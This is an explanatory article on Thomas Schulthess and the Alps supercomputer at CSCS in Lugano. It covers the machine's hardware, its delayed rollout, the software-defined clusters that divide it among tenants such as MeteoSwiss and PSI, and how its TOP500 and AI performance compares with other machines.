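# Thomas Schulthess on the Alps supercomputer as infrastructure for science and AI

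## Schulthess, his computing centre and the machine

Thomas Schulthess is a computational physicist who studies matter by simulating it on computers. He is a professor at ETH Zurich and has directed the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano since 2008. The centre's main machine is Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 NVIDIA processing units that ETH Zurich inaugurated on 14 September 2024. Scientists use it for simulations, the Swiss weather service for forecasts, and AI researchers for training language models. In talks, papers and interviews, Schulthess has argued that Alps is more than just a bigger computer. He focuses on how very different users can share one machine and how much computing capacity a small country can have of its own.

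### The physicist and the centre

Schulthess took his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 1994 with a thesis on metal alloys that combined experimental data with simulations. He then moved to the United States. According to the CSCS announcement of his appointment in 2008, he worked for twelve years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee and a leading centre for supercomputing, and led its 30-person computational materials science group from 2002. His own research was on the magnetism of very small metal particles.

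He also won his Gordon Bell Prizes at Oak Ridge. The prize honours the scientific programs that run fastest on the world's largest machines. Speed is measured in flop/s, or arithmetic operations per second; a petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18. A speed means little unless the precision is also given, because a processor can do more operations per second when it stores each number with fewer digits. The 2008 prize went to a program that ran at 1.35 petaflop/s and was used to study high-temperature superconductors. DOE, the US energy department, counted it as one of only two real scientific applications that had passed a petaflop/s by then, and credited both to teams under Schulthess. The 2009 prize went to a program for magnetic systems, which reached 1.84 petaflop/s.

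Accounts differ on who led the team that won the second prize. The biography printed by Schulthess's hosts at the CHPC Conference says he led both winning teams, while hpc-ch's *Team with Prof. Schulthess wins a Gordon Bell Prize* (2009) names Markus Eisenbach of Oak Ridge as the leader. The notice also calls the winners Schulthess's research team, so he may well have headed the group while Eisenbach led the prize entry.

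The Swiss government decided in 1985 to spend CHF 40 million on a national computing centre, and CSCS opened in 1991. According to CSCS's *Milestones*, the centre had eight directors in the 17 years before Schulthess took over in October 2008. His predecessor, an acting director, had come in to steady it after what CSCS called "personnel unrest". Schulthess has now been director for 18 years, and the staff has grown from about 40 to 140 in that time.

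CSCS builds and runs computers for other people's research and does almost none of its own. Most of this work goes through its User Lab. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for free computing time, and other scientists review the applications. The centre also works for particular institutions. It has hosted the forecasts of MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, since 2001, and runs a cluster that analyses data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva.

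Swiss taxpayers pay most of the cost. The Confederation funds the ETH Domain, a group of two universities and four national laboratories. The Domain's board pays for the research infrastructure and ETH Zurich pays to operate it, as Schulthess explained in an interview with Ulmer (2021). MeteoSwiss pays for its own part. CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* shows that the centre spent about CHF 65.5 million in 2025, of which CHF 47.8 million went to the User Lab and the rest fell under third parties. The amount of outside money coming in is less clear. Schulthess put it at around 20% in Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer*. CSCS's profile of itself, *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026), gives about CHF 8 million, or nearer 12% of the 2025 spending. The two figures may cover different things.

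Schulthess gives this funding as the reason for keeping commercial work off the machine. Even a company that paid the full cost of its jobs would be using publicly subsidised equipment, and "subsidies don't scale", he told Computer Weekly. Presumably he means that more paying customers would require more public money. Companies may join research projects at CSCS if they cover the costs of the collaboration. The 2026 profile lists industry among the centre's users, which probably means that firms can do research on Alps but cannot run commercial services there.

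### From one chip to the whole machine

A supercomputer uses a very large number of processors for one calculation. A weather forecasting program, for example, divides the atmosphere into small boxes and gives each processor some of them. Because air moves between boxes, the processors have to exchange results with their neighbours after every small step forward in time before any of them can continue. If the network between them is slow, the processors sit idle. This kind of work is called high-performance computing, or HPC, and the network matters about as much as the processors do.

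A CPU, the general-purpose processor in any laptop, handles varied instructions, while a GPU, originally designed for graphics, does many simple calculations at once. Physical simulation and AI both consist largely of such calculations, so the same GPUs can serve both.

The basic unit of Alps is NVIDIA's GH200, or Grace Hopper, which joins one CPU and one GPU by a fast link. The CPU has 72 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and the GPU has 96 gigabytes of much faster memory. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on large machines, points out that the CPU could support 512 gigabytes, four times what CSCS bought.

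Four GH200s make a node, the smallest part of the machine that operators start up and assign as a unit. Every processor in a node can address all 896 gigabytes of its memory as if it were one store, but some parts are slower to access than others. In *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, including Schulthess, measured memory operations within and between these nodes and found that programmers have to place their data carefully.

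Data moves more slowly between nodes than within one. Each GH200 has its own network card, which connects it to Slingshot, HPE's network linking all the computing nodes and storage in Alps. *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)*, a set of slides by Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues, lists speeds of 150 gigabytes per second between two GH200s in the same node and 25 from a GH200 out to the network. Programmers therefore have good reason to keep the parts of a calculation that exchange the most data on one node.

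Alps has 2,688 of these nodes, in 24 cabinets arranged in four rows. Liquid cools them without fans, and water from Lake Lugano carries the heat away. CSCS's *Alps Hardware* explains that an eighth of the cabinet slots are left empty so that each GPU can draw more power. Alps also has 100 petabytes of disk storage and, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), another 5 petabytes of faster flash memory.

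The Grace Hopper nodes are only the largest of five groups, which CSCS added over four years.

| Node type | In Alps since | Nodes | Processors in each node | GPUs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GH200 | 2024 | 2,688 | 4 GH200 (one CPU and one GPU each) | 10,752 |
| AMD Rome | 2020 | 1,024 | 2 CPUs | none |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2021 | 144 | 1 CPU, 4 GPUs | 576 |
| AMD MI300A | second half of 2024 | 128 | 4 combined CPU-GPU chips | 512 |
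| AMD MI250X | 2022 | 24 | 1 CPU, 4 GPUs | 96 |

Lockwood calls the result "a Frankenstein Cray EX supercomputer", Cray EX being the HPE product line it belongs to. CSCS mixed the hardware deliberately. Schulthess told Computer Weekly that the centre had weighed NVIDIA against AMD and "went for both", to serve different kinds of work and to let software developers try their programs on different hardware. There are only 24 AMD MI250X nodes, too few for much large-scale science, but they match the nodes of Frontier at Oak Ridge and of LUMI, a European machine in Finland in which Switzerland has a share, so a Swiss team can write its code in Lugano and run it at full size on LUMI.

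Nine in ten of the GPUs in Alps are in the Grace Hopper nodes, and people who talk about the power of Alps nearly always mean those nodes. A few parts of the system are at other sites, including a cabinet at EPFL, the other federal institute of technology, in Lausanne, and another in Bologna next to the archive of the European weather centre.

### From the 2015 review to the inauguration

Alps's predecessor, Piz Daint, began in 2012 as a Cray computer with CPUs only. CSCS added GPUs in 2013, which, according to Schulthess's biography, made it the first centre in Europe with a GPU-accelerated supercomputer in productive use. ETH Zurich then paid CHF 40 million for an upgrade that started in late 2016. In June 2017, Piz Daint ranked third among the world's supercomputers, Feldman (2017) reported in *Swiss Deploy Worlds Fastest GPU-Powered Supercomputer*.

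In 2015 a panel of outside experts reviewed the centre. Schulthess told Computer Weekly that the panel said CSCS had done a great job with Piz Daint and now had to face the challenges of data and complex workflows. A workflow is a chain of steps, such as fetching measurements, simulating and analysing the output, each of which may need different software.

Piz Daint was badly suited to that. Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess (2025) describe the problems from the operators' side in *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure*. The manufacturer delivered the system software as one large bundle, tuned to the hardware, and everybody on the machine had to use it. An update changed many components at once, so scientists had to rebuild their programs and recheck their results. Fixes for bugs and security holes came monthly or quarterly, and installing them took the whole computer out of service for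 hours or days. CSCS ran a second software environment on Piz Daint for the data from CERN, but according to HPCwire's *Into the Alps* (2023), this took several years of difficult manual work because the machine was not designed for it.

So the centre looked for a different design. Cray was then rebuilding its system software as a set of small independent services, as commercial cloud providers do, and CSCS chose Cray in 2018 to 2019. HPE bought Cray in 2019. The first phase of Alps, the 1,024 AMD Rome nodes, followed in October 2020. The pandemic held up the shipment from the United States, but HPE gave the Swiss engineers remote access to the hardware over the summer, and delays stayed small.

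The rest took much longer. In March 2021 Ulmer asked Schulthess why the expansion would last until 2023, and he replied, "Because the product we want is not fully developed yet." He meant the software, which he thought needed two more years. He said Alps would completely replace Piz Daint by April 2023. On 12 April 2021 CSCS, HPE and NVIDIA announced the full system, which was due to come online in 2023 (CSCS, 2021).

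In March 2023, a month before Piz Daint was to retire, Schulthess told an NVIDIA conference that CSCS was still waiting for engineering samples of the Grace Hopper chip. He now expected "about 5,000" of them to be in place by the end of the year. The first delivery reached Lugano on 24 January 2024 and the last on 5 June. CSCS accepted Alps in July, ETH Zurich held the inauguration in September, and regular production began in January 2025. CSCS shut down Piz Daint that same month, 21 months after the date Schulthess had given Ulmer. On 1 July 2024 the materials research institute Empa had warned its scientists in its *CSCS Updates* that Piz Daint would be shut down by the end of September, adding that CSCS had given no exact dates.

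Alps was more than a year and a half later than first planned, and about twice the size Schulthess had described in March 2023.

The chip was probably the main reason for the delay, since CSCS could not install what NVIDIA had not yet delivered. But the software also had problems, which Schulthess has openly acknowledged. In *Sovereign AI and Data*, a set of slides, Schulthess (2026) called the first version of the management software "monolithic and inflexible" and wrote of its 2020 delivery that "we’ve been backing out of design flaws ever since". He put some of the blame on his own centre, which had been slow to adopt the new way of working and went through a reorganisation and then what he called a cultural transformation between 2021 and 2024. These are serious admissions, because they concern the part of Alps that he considers new, and he had said that without this software the machine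 "would lose a lot of its value for me".

Schulthess's first claim is that Alps is an infrastructure and not just a computer. "We are not simply procuring a new computer", he said in the 2021 announcement, and he has maintained this view since. CSCS can use software to divide Alps into separate clusters, each fitted to one group of users. *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026), an article from ETH Zurich in Netzwoche, compares older supercomputers to a single runway on which everyone queues to land, and Alps to an airport with several runways and many terminals. Whether the comparison holds depends on how separate the clusters are.

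His second claim is about computing power. The 2021 announcement said Alps was "expected to be the world’s most powerful AI-capable supercomputer". Two of Schulthess's slides from April 2026 use that phrase as their heading, with a question mark added.

The third claim is that Alps gives Switzerland its own AI capacity. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), he called Alps by far the largest computing resource in the country and said it made possible Apertus, the open language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS trained on it. He qualified this claim by saying that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous. Alps itself relies on chips from an American company, and CSCS had to wait for them.

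## How one machine is divided among many users

### What Schulthess means by infrastructure

In 2021, CSCS ran Piz Daint for most scientists, a separate computer for MeteoSwiss and several smaller systems. Schulthess told Ulmer that in future there would be "only one infrastructure", and MeteoSwiss would work on one or more partitions of it. He said in 2021 that CSCS was not simply buying a new computer, and he called the computer "the means to an end", the end being the research infrastructure.

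Schulthess uses the word "infrastructure" in two senses. In science policy, a research infrastructure is a large instrument that outside researchers can apply to use, and he compares CSCS with SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI). Piz Daint already met that description. In cloud computing, infrastructure means the processors, storage and network connections on which other people build their own services. This sense is new at CSCS. The centre uses these resources to build what it calls platforms, each for one community, such as climate researchers. In their slides, Bianco and colleagues promise that a platform "will look like a dedicated supercomputer" to its community. If so, its users should get the software they need and not notice anyone else on the machine.

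Users of older supercomputers had to adapt to the machine, Schulthess told Computer Weekly. He compared such a machine to a hammer and said users had to "make everything look like a nail".

Schulthess starts with the differences between the sciences. Weather forecasters run the same program every few hours and have to deliver their forecasts on time. AI researchers change their software constantly and want to bring their own. Experimenters at PSI can produce several terabytes of data in a session and need to process them at once. A conventional supercomputer, like Piz Daint, gives all its users the same software. According to Martinasso and colleagues, even a new version of Slurm, the program that queues jobs and assigns them to nodes, had to wait for the manufacturer's release schedule. Adding a different Linux system with its own kernel was nearly impossible.

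Commercial clouds solve this problem with virtualisation. A layer of software between the hardware and the operating system makes one physical computer behave like several, and each customer can install what they like. CSCS ruled this out because the extra layer slows the computer down. Martinasso and colleagues give no measurement of the slowdown, so this is the least supported step in the argument.

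In a small test reported in *Beyond Pre-Training*, Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on two Grace Hopper nodes. Training took 1,165 seconds under Kubernetes, the program that most cloud providers use to run services, when the nodes exchanged data over Slingshot by the ordinary internet protocol. It took 81 seconds under Slurm with Slingshot's own protocol. The test shows how much speed a supercomputer can lose when software cannot use the network hardware directly. The results are preliminary, and they give only an indirect hint about virtualisation, because the slow run did not use virtual machines on the Grace Hopper nodes.

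CSCS therefore leaves the nodes whole and uses software to group and configure them. It calls such a group, together with the services that run on it, a versatile software-defined cluster, or vCluster.

### How CSCS builds a cluster

Martinasso and colleagues describe three layers. The bottom one supplies bare nodes, the middle one turns them into a working cluster, and the top one holds the scientists' own software.

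An administrator begins by labelling nodes. HPE's Cray System Management (CSM), the software that controls Alps, can act on all nodes with the same label, for example by restarting them. CSCS wrote a tool called Manta that checks whether a person has rights over a label before passing their commands for those nodes to CSM.

The labelled nodes then start from a minimal image, a file containing little more than the kernel, drivers and hardware libraries. They have no disks, so every restart begins from a clean copy. If the cluster needs to be isolated, the Slingshot switches put its nodes on their own virtual network and block other traffic.

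At this point a node for weather forecasting differs little from a node for AI. The difference comes from a text file of about 100 lines. It lists 10 to 20 services, such as Slurm, user login, storage and health checks, with the location of each one's code and the version to install. The file for Daint, the main cluster of the general user programme, begins with the settings common to all CSCS clusters and the label "daint", followed by the storage each node should connect to. A program called Nomad then installs the services on the nodes. Some parts, such as Slurm's central controller, run on separate servers.

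Nobody may change a running cluster by hand. An engineer who wants a newer version of Slurm edits the version number in the text file, and a colleague reviews the edit. An operator then starts an automatic procedure that builds a small temporary copy of the cluster on a few nodes and tests it. If the copy passes, the procedure destroys it, and the operator can start a second procedure that updates the real cluster. Every earlier version of the file remains on record, so engineers can go back to one that worked.

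Users add their own software last. They can pack a programming environment or a finished application into a single file with a CSCS tool called uenv and load it when needed. AI researchers mostly use containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. With either method, system updates should no longer force scientists to rebuild their programs, as they did on Piz Daint.

The layers also work together when a node breaks down. One of the services checks each node before and after every job. If it finds a fault, it restarts the node. If that fails, it removes the node from both Slurm and Nomad, so that it gets no new jobs, and sends the administrator a repair request with the logs. After the repair, another automatic procedure returns the node to its cluster, where it receives the listed services again without manual setup.

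CSCS was running 16 vClusters in May 2025 and planned eight more for that quarter, according to *CSCS’ journey towards complete platform automation in a multi-tenant environment* (Dabin, Bonesana and Gila, 2025).

For scientists the change was larger than Schulthess had promised. He told Ulmer that users of Piz Daint would be able to move to the new system "without any adjustments". In July 2024 the climate modelling centre C2SM warned its members of "major changes" that went beyond the hardware. In *Switching to Alps* (2024), C2SM invited them to a two-hour workshop on the virtual clusters and on uenv. The training was short, but somebody also had to adapt the group's software tools to uenv.

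### MeteoSwiss and the Paul Scherrer Institute

A tenant is an institution with its own separate part of a shared machine. The best-known tenant of Alps is MeteoSwiss. At the inauguration, Schulthess said that the forecasts in the MeteoSwiss phone app come from simulations on Alps (Euronews, *Switzerland unveils new supercomputer 'Alps,' already ranked sixth in the world*, 2024). MeteoSwiss's part of Alps has about 100 nodes with NVIDIA's older A100 chips. The forecasts run on these, not on the Grace Hopper nodes that make Alps one of the world's largest machines.

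*Redefining Weather Forecasting Systems*, by Bianco, Kraushaar and colleagues, describes how MeteoSwiss runs its weather model, ICON, many times for each forecast, with slight variations, to see how far the results spread. Every three hours, 11 runs forecast the next 33 hours at a resolution of 1.1 kilometres and must finish within 55 minutes. Every six hours, 21 runs forecast the next five days at 2 kilometres and must finish within 45 minutes. Each run uses eight GPUs, so the five-day forecast needs 168 GPUs, or 42 nodes.

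Schulthess agreed with Computer Weekly that fitting the national forecast into a partition showed the size of Alps, and added that it also showed the range of work the machine can handle. The forecast is better evidence of range than of size, since it uses only 168 of the machine's 10,752 GPUs. The live forecasts run on a fixed set of nodes because any unrelated job on them could make the forecast late, although naturalsciences.ch's *The introduction of the new weather model ICON marks a milestone* had promised MeteoSwiss "almost unlimited computing power".

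So far, AI forecasting has done little to change this. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) reports that the operational version of a Swiss AI weather model was trained on at most 64 A100 GPUs in Alps. Some other training ran on Santis, the Grace Hopper cluster for climate research.

MeteoSwiss has gained most in reliability. It has two identical clusters, one in Lugano and one at EPFL in Lausanne. One produces the live forecasts while researchers use the other, and the two swap roles when a site needs maintenance or fails. Engineers once had to work to keep two such systems alike, but now they install the same images at both sites. In 2025, some basic network services still lacked a full copy at each site, and MeteoSwiss, which had moved to Alps early and under strict requirements, was not yet making full use of vClusters.

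PSI is a harder test, because it wanted to run its part of Alps itself. This national laboratory in Villigen operates several large research accelerators. Its data centre was full, and an upgrade to one of its light sources was about to produce much more data, so PSI had to either build another data centre or compute elsewhere. It asked CSCS for about 100 CPU nodes and ten Grace Hopper nodes, which became a cluster called Merlin-7.

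di Maria, Gamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure as a Service with Strong Tenant Separation on a Supercomputer*, a joint paper by the two institutions, explain who controls what. PSI's engineers have full administrator rights on their nodes, install their own services and restart the nodes through Manta. CSCS did not give them direct access to CSM, because a command there could affect all of Alps. The nodes use PSI's network addresses, and researchers log in with their PSI accounts. The storage systems then available for Alps could not keep tenants apart, so CSCS bought a separate one for PSI, which PSI manages.

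Russo (2025), writing for CSCS, calls PSI the first customer to use Alps in this way. About 90 research groups at the institute use the cluster. Alun Ashton, the institute's head of scientific computing, promised in PSI's *Merlin-7* that "[n]othing will change for our users".

Getting there took three years, and PSI had to make some adjustments. CSCS's upgrades to the shared machine required downtime and sometimes disrupted PSI's work. PSI's engineers needed their administrator rights before the network separation was ready, so the two institutions signed a security agreement to cover the gap. CSM supported only HPE's version of SUSE Linux, so PSI could not use the installation tools it had built for Red Hat Linux. PSI postponed moving users because of "some remaining issues with the platform", according to an early version of its user guide, *About Merlin7*. The later version dates regular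 production from the beginning of June 2025. PSI still keeps part of the previous cluster for special uses that are incompatible with the new one, according to PSI's *The Merlin HPC Cluster*.

Merlin-7 is nevertheless the best evidence for Schulthess's idea. An outside institution runs part of a supercomputer as if the machine were in its own building, which it could hardly have done on Piz Daint. The choice of Linux shows that this freedom did not extend to the manufacturer's software.

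### Who gets the Grace Hopper nodes

The three largest platforms on Alps have most of its 2,688 Grace Hopper nodes. Martinasso and colleagues gave these approximate numbers in 2025, and the shares are calculated from that total.

| Platform | Main cluster | Grace Hopper nodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Clariden | 1,300 | 48% |
| General user programme | Daint | 600 | 22% |
| Climate and weather research | Santis | 500 | 19% |
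| Remainder | – | 288 | 11% |

The cluster names come from CSCS's *Alps Clusters*. The remainder presumably includes PSI's ten nodes and some that CSCS keeps for tests. The climate platform has 60 petabytes of storage and serves EXCLAIM, a project that simulates the climate at a resolution of about a kilometre.

AI thus has more nodes than the general user programme and climate research combined. CSCS can also give it more nodes temporarily, and Bianco and colleagues advertise this "elasticity" on two of their slides as a way to prioritise AI work. While the language model Apertus was being trained, CSCS lent the AI platform extra nodes to meet release deadlines. At other times, other priority work took most of the machine, and AI got only enough nodes to keep the training moving. Engineers relabel and reconfigure the nodes, which was "still a manual operational process" in April 2026, according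 to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*.

Every node that one platform gains has to come from another platform or from the few nodes not assigned to any. If 300 nodes moved from the general user programme to the AI platform, the AI platform would grow by less than a quarter, while the user programme would shrink by half. The engineers do not report how many nodes they moved for Apertus or how much longer other scientists had to wait as a result.

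Jähn (2025), in *ICON Meeting 2025/1*, the minutes of a group of climate researchers, recorded on 17 April 2025 that Santis was back in service after large-scale runs and benchmarks on Alps from 7 to 11 April. Santis then had 396 compute nodes, about 100 fewer than the round figure in the table. It is unclear from the minutes whose runs these were, but a group with a dedicated supercomputer would not have had to give it up for another group's runs.

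Fixed boundaries also waste capacity. CSCS has set aside about a dozen Alps nodes for AI services that must always be available, such as answering requests to Apertus. When few requests come in, for example at night, these nodes may sit idle while jobs queue elsewhere. Conciatore and colleagues acknowledge this "resource fragmentation" as a limitation and are looking for ways to move nodes automatically, though in 2026 they still called that work exploratory. A commercial cloud can fill such gaps more easily by putting several customers on one physical computer, an option CSCS gave up when it decided against virtualisation.

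The platforms also interfere with each other where they share storage. When the Apertus team converted its training text into the numerical form a model uses, the load temporarily reduced other users' access to the file system. Later, unrelated jobs on the same storage slowed the training. Some users also collected web data on such a scale that outside network providers suspected an attack. If those providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they needed.

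MeteoSwiss's live forecasts and PSI avoid the storage problem because they have their own file systems. For the others, CSCS can give each cluster a separate directory on a shared system, which keeps files apart but does not stop one group from slowing another. All vClusters also share one network, which CSCS (2026) described in a security talk as having "potential logical isolation between tenants". CSCS therefore adds network separation where a tenant needs it. The centre plans a stricter kind of cluster for medical data, in which the institution that owns the data would hold the encryption keys and CSCS could not read anything.

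### What the flexibility costs

Martinasso and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. Two teams of about 20 engineers each did most of the work on Piz Daint. In 2025 CSCS had 11 engineering teams with about 100 people in all, though these cover more than Alps's clusters. System administrators now work much like software developers, and many found the change hard. When an automatic procedure fails, engineers have to search through several layers of software and logs in different places, and it can be hard to tell whether the hardware, the services or the user's program is at fault.

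Small clusters are a particular problem because each needs maintenance and tests, however few people use it, and can be expensive unless it shares most of its parts with others. CSCS is therefore standardising its clusters, which is sensible but reduces the freedom they were supposed to give.

The paper weighs these costs against the ability to update a cluster without stopping it. In a rolling update, some nodes receive the new software while the rest keep working, whereas an update on Piz Daint stopped the whole machine. This would be a large gain, but CSCS had not fully achieved it in 2025. Dabin and colleagues, speaking at the same conference, marked automated testing and rolling updates as "work in progress" and called the path to complete automation "still long, curvy and steep". Conciatore and colleagues mention several maintenance periods on Alps after September 2025, some affecting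 the whole site. Their service cluster had no unplanned downtime in those months, partly because its control programs run on ordinary servers outside Alps.

A stronger reply is that the record of earlier versions lets engineers restore the last one that worked if an update causes trouble, and look for the fault afterwards. The fault is no easier to find, but users wait less.

The third reply is to share the work. CSCS has committed to publishing the complete vCluster technology as open-source software and wants other centres to help maintain it. It also plans to replace CSM with OpenCHAMI, a management system it is developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the University of Bristol and HPE. Schulthess told Computer Weekly that this software would keep changing for another two or three years. With OpenCHAMI, CSCS would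 no longer depend on one manufacturer's management software, the source of many of its difficulties. Until then, its engineers have to run Alps while preparing to replace its management software.

Other organisations have started to adopt parts of the design. HPE developed its own product for managing tenants, and di Maria and colleagues credit CSCS's example for this. The most concrete trial comes from EPFL, a close partner of CSCS. Giraldo, Grivel and colleagues built an equivalent of MeteoSwiss's cluster on Google's commercial cloud and ran the ICON forecasting workflow on it (*Shipping HPC Ecosystems Across Platforms*, 2025). They needed at least two nodes with four A100 GPUs each, and shut the cluster down afterwards to avoid paying for idle machines. They do not compare its speed with that of Alps.

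## What "one of the most powerful" means

In September 2024, Euronews described Alps as one of the most powerful machines of its kind. Such statements are usually based on TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they do high-precision arithmetic. AI developers care more about speed at much lower precision, and climate scientists care about how fast a climate model runs. Alps does better on some of these measures than on others, and newer machines have been overtaking it since it opened.

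### The TOP500 test

TOP500 appears every June and November. Owners submit their own results, so the list can omit very fast computers. The test, called High-Performance Linpack (HPL), has the machine solve a huge set of linear equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. The machine stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. The number of operations is about two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations, and the speed is the number of operations divided by the running time. TOP500 lists 15.4 million equations for Alps, or about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which take a little over an hour and a half at 434.9 petaflop/s.

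| List | Rank of Alps | Speed (petaflop/s) | New machines ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 6 | 270.0 | – |
| November 2024 | 7 | 434.9 | El Capitan, HPC6 |
| June 2025 | 8 | 434.9 | JUPITER |
| November 2025 | 8 | 434.9 | none |
| June 2026 | 10 | 434.9 | LineShine, HPC7 |
| November 2026 | 10 | 434.9 | none |

Alps ranked eighth in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) and tenth in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) the following June, although its speed had not changed. Two of the machines ahead of it, HPC6 and HPC7, belong to the Italian oil company Eni.

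CSCS was still installing Alps in June 2024, and the core counts on the list give an idea of how much was running. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has 23,536 of the same GH200 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), and its core count is exactly 204 per chip. At that ratio, CSCS used 6,400 chips for the first result and 10,400 for the second, which was still 352 short of the full 10,752. With all of them, Alps would probably have reached about 450 petaflop/s. That would put it ahead of Japan's Fugaku, at 442.0, and make it ninth today, so a difference of one place means little.

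The speed gap between Alps and the fastest machines is more informative than its rank. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads with 2,198.4 petaflop/s, five times the speed of Alps. JUPITER reached 1,000 petaflop/s, 2.3 times the speed of Alps, with 2.3 times as many chips in the test.

Alps stayed in tenth place in November 2026 partly because few new systems entered the TOP500. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports only 27, the fewest in the list's history. The fastest of them, South Korea's Hangang, reached 342.6 petaflop/s and ranked 12th.

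Schulthess told Euronews that a standard laptop would need 40,000 years for the calculations Alps can do in a day. Dividing Alps's 434.9 petaflop/s by the roughly 14.6 million days in 40,000 years gives a laptop speed of about 30 billion operations per second, which is slow. A recent laptop can do several hundred billion 64-bit operations per second if the program uses all its cores well, which would cut the time to a few thousand years. The comparison also covers only arithmetic, and no laptop could hold the equations in the TOP500 run, which take up about 1.9 petabytes.

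HPL is an imperfect guide to performance on scientific work because processors running it rarely have to wait for memory. They can do many operations with each number they fetch, while in most simulations they do only a few before they need the next one. TOP500 therefore also publishes results for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), a test in which each equation contains only a few unknowns and memory speed matters much more.

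Alps reaches 3.67 petaflop/s on HPCG, less than 1% of its HPL speed. All large machines are much slower on HPCG than on HPL, but the drop is smaller for some. Fugaku is almost level with Alps on HPL and more than four times as fast on HPCG, so it may be a much better machine for programs limited by memory access. LUMI, which ranks just below Alps on the main list, is also faster than Alps on HPCG.

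### Speed for AI

Neural networks still work when their numbers have only a few digits, so developers train most networks with 16-bit numbers and some with 8-bit numbers. The GPU in a GH200 is a version of NVIDIA's H100, which can do about 0.99 petaflop/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. For all 10,752 chips, the 16-bit peak is 10.6 exaflop/s, or 24 times the TOP500 result. This peak is the speed if every GPU calculated all the time, and no program reaches it because GPUs sometimes have to wait for data.

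The 2021 announcement called Alps "AI-capable" with this kind of speed in mind. CSCS (2021) also promised that Alps would train GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, in two days. That would be seven times faster than Selene, NVIDIA's own supercomputer, which the announcement rated at "2.8-AI exaflops".

The unit makes Selene look faster than it was. It appears to include a feature of NVIDIA's chips that doubles their speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zero, which is seldom the case in training. The promise about GPT-3 does not depend on that unit, however. OpenAI needed about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train the model, and two days have 172,800 seconds:

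3.14 × 10^23 ÷ 172,800 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second

Alps would thus have to sustain 1.8 exaflop/s, or 17% of its 16-bit peak. On paper it is easily fast enough, since well-tuned training programs often reach a third of the peak or more. At one third, the whole machine would finish in about a day. Even the 1,300 nodes that CSCS gives its AI platform could finish in two days at 35% of their peak.

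But GPT-3 was four years old when Alps opened, and the largest models had become much larger. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on computing for AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Running at a third of its peak speed, all of Alps would take about four and a half years to perform that many.

Later versions of the 2021 slogan, "world's most powerful AI-capable supercomputer", are more cautious. Bianco and colleagues, including Schulthess, put a question mark after it in their 2025 slides, and Schulthess did the same in April 2026. The biography that the CHPC Conference printed in 2025 calls Alps the highest-performing such research facility "in academia", as of 2024.

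He was right to retreat, because Alps is far smaller than the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI measures these in H100 equivalents, dividing a cluster's highest rated speed by the 8-bit speed of one H100. It warns that the result is more a "sense" than a precise measurement, but the gap is wide enough that a rough measure is sufficient. Each GH200 contains one H100, so Alps comes to about 10,750 H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 on 2 September 2024, twelve days before Alps was inaugurated in Lugano. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had reached 760,000, about 70 times as many as Alps.

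Alps was not first among public machines either. TOP500 reports a third test, HPL-MxP, in which the computer does most of the calculation at low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Alps is not in the top ten. At JUPITER's speed per chip, it would reach about 3.5 exaflop/s and rank seventh, so CSCS probably never submitted a result. Aurora and Frontier, two older machines at American laboratories, scored 11.6 and 11.4 exaflop/s, both above Alps's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision.

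The three tests order the machines quite differently, as the results from June 2026 show.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.000 | no result | 7.92 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.442 | 16.00 | 2.0 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 0.435 | 3.67 | not in the top ten |
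| CHIE-4, Japan | 0.135 | 3.76 | 3.3 |

LineShine is more than twice as fast as JUPITER at 64 bits but no faster in the low-precision test. CHIE-4, which SoftBank built from a newer generation of NVIDIA chips, has less than a third of the 64-bit speed of Alps but would probably come close to Alps at low precision.

The biography's narrower claim is plausible for 2024 if "academia" means universities and excludes government laboratories. It became much harder to defend in 2025, when JUPITER arrived with more than twice as many of the chips Alps uses. JUPITER may not count as academic under that definition, because Forschungszentrum Jülich, which runs it, is a national research centre, while CSCS belongs to a university, but the distinction hardly matters to a researcher choosing where to train a model. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* reports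 that JUPITER was still Europe's most powerful supercomputer in November 2026.

Most of the largest AI clusters never appear on the TOP500 list, though Microsoft's Eagle was number seven in June 2026. Companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the list's 64-bit test, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* puts their share of AI computing capacity at 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. A place in the top ten is therefore a much weaker measure of a country's position in AI than of its position in scientific computing.

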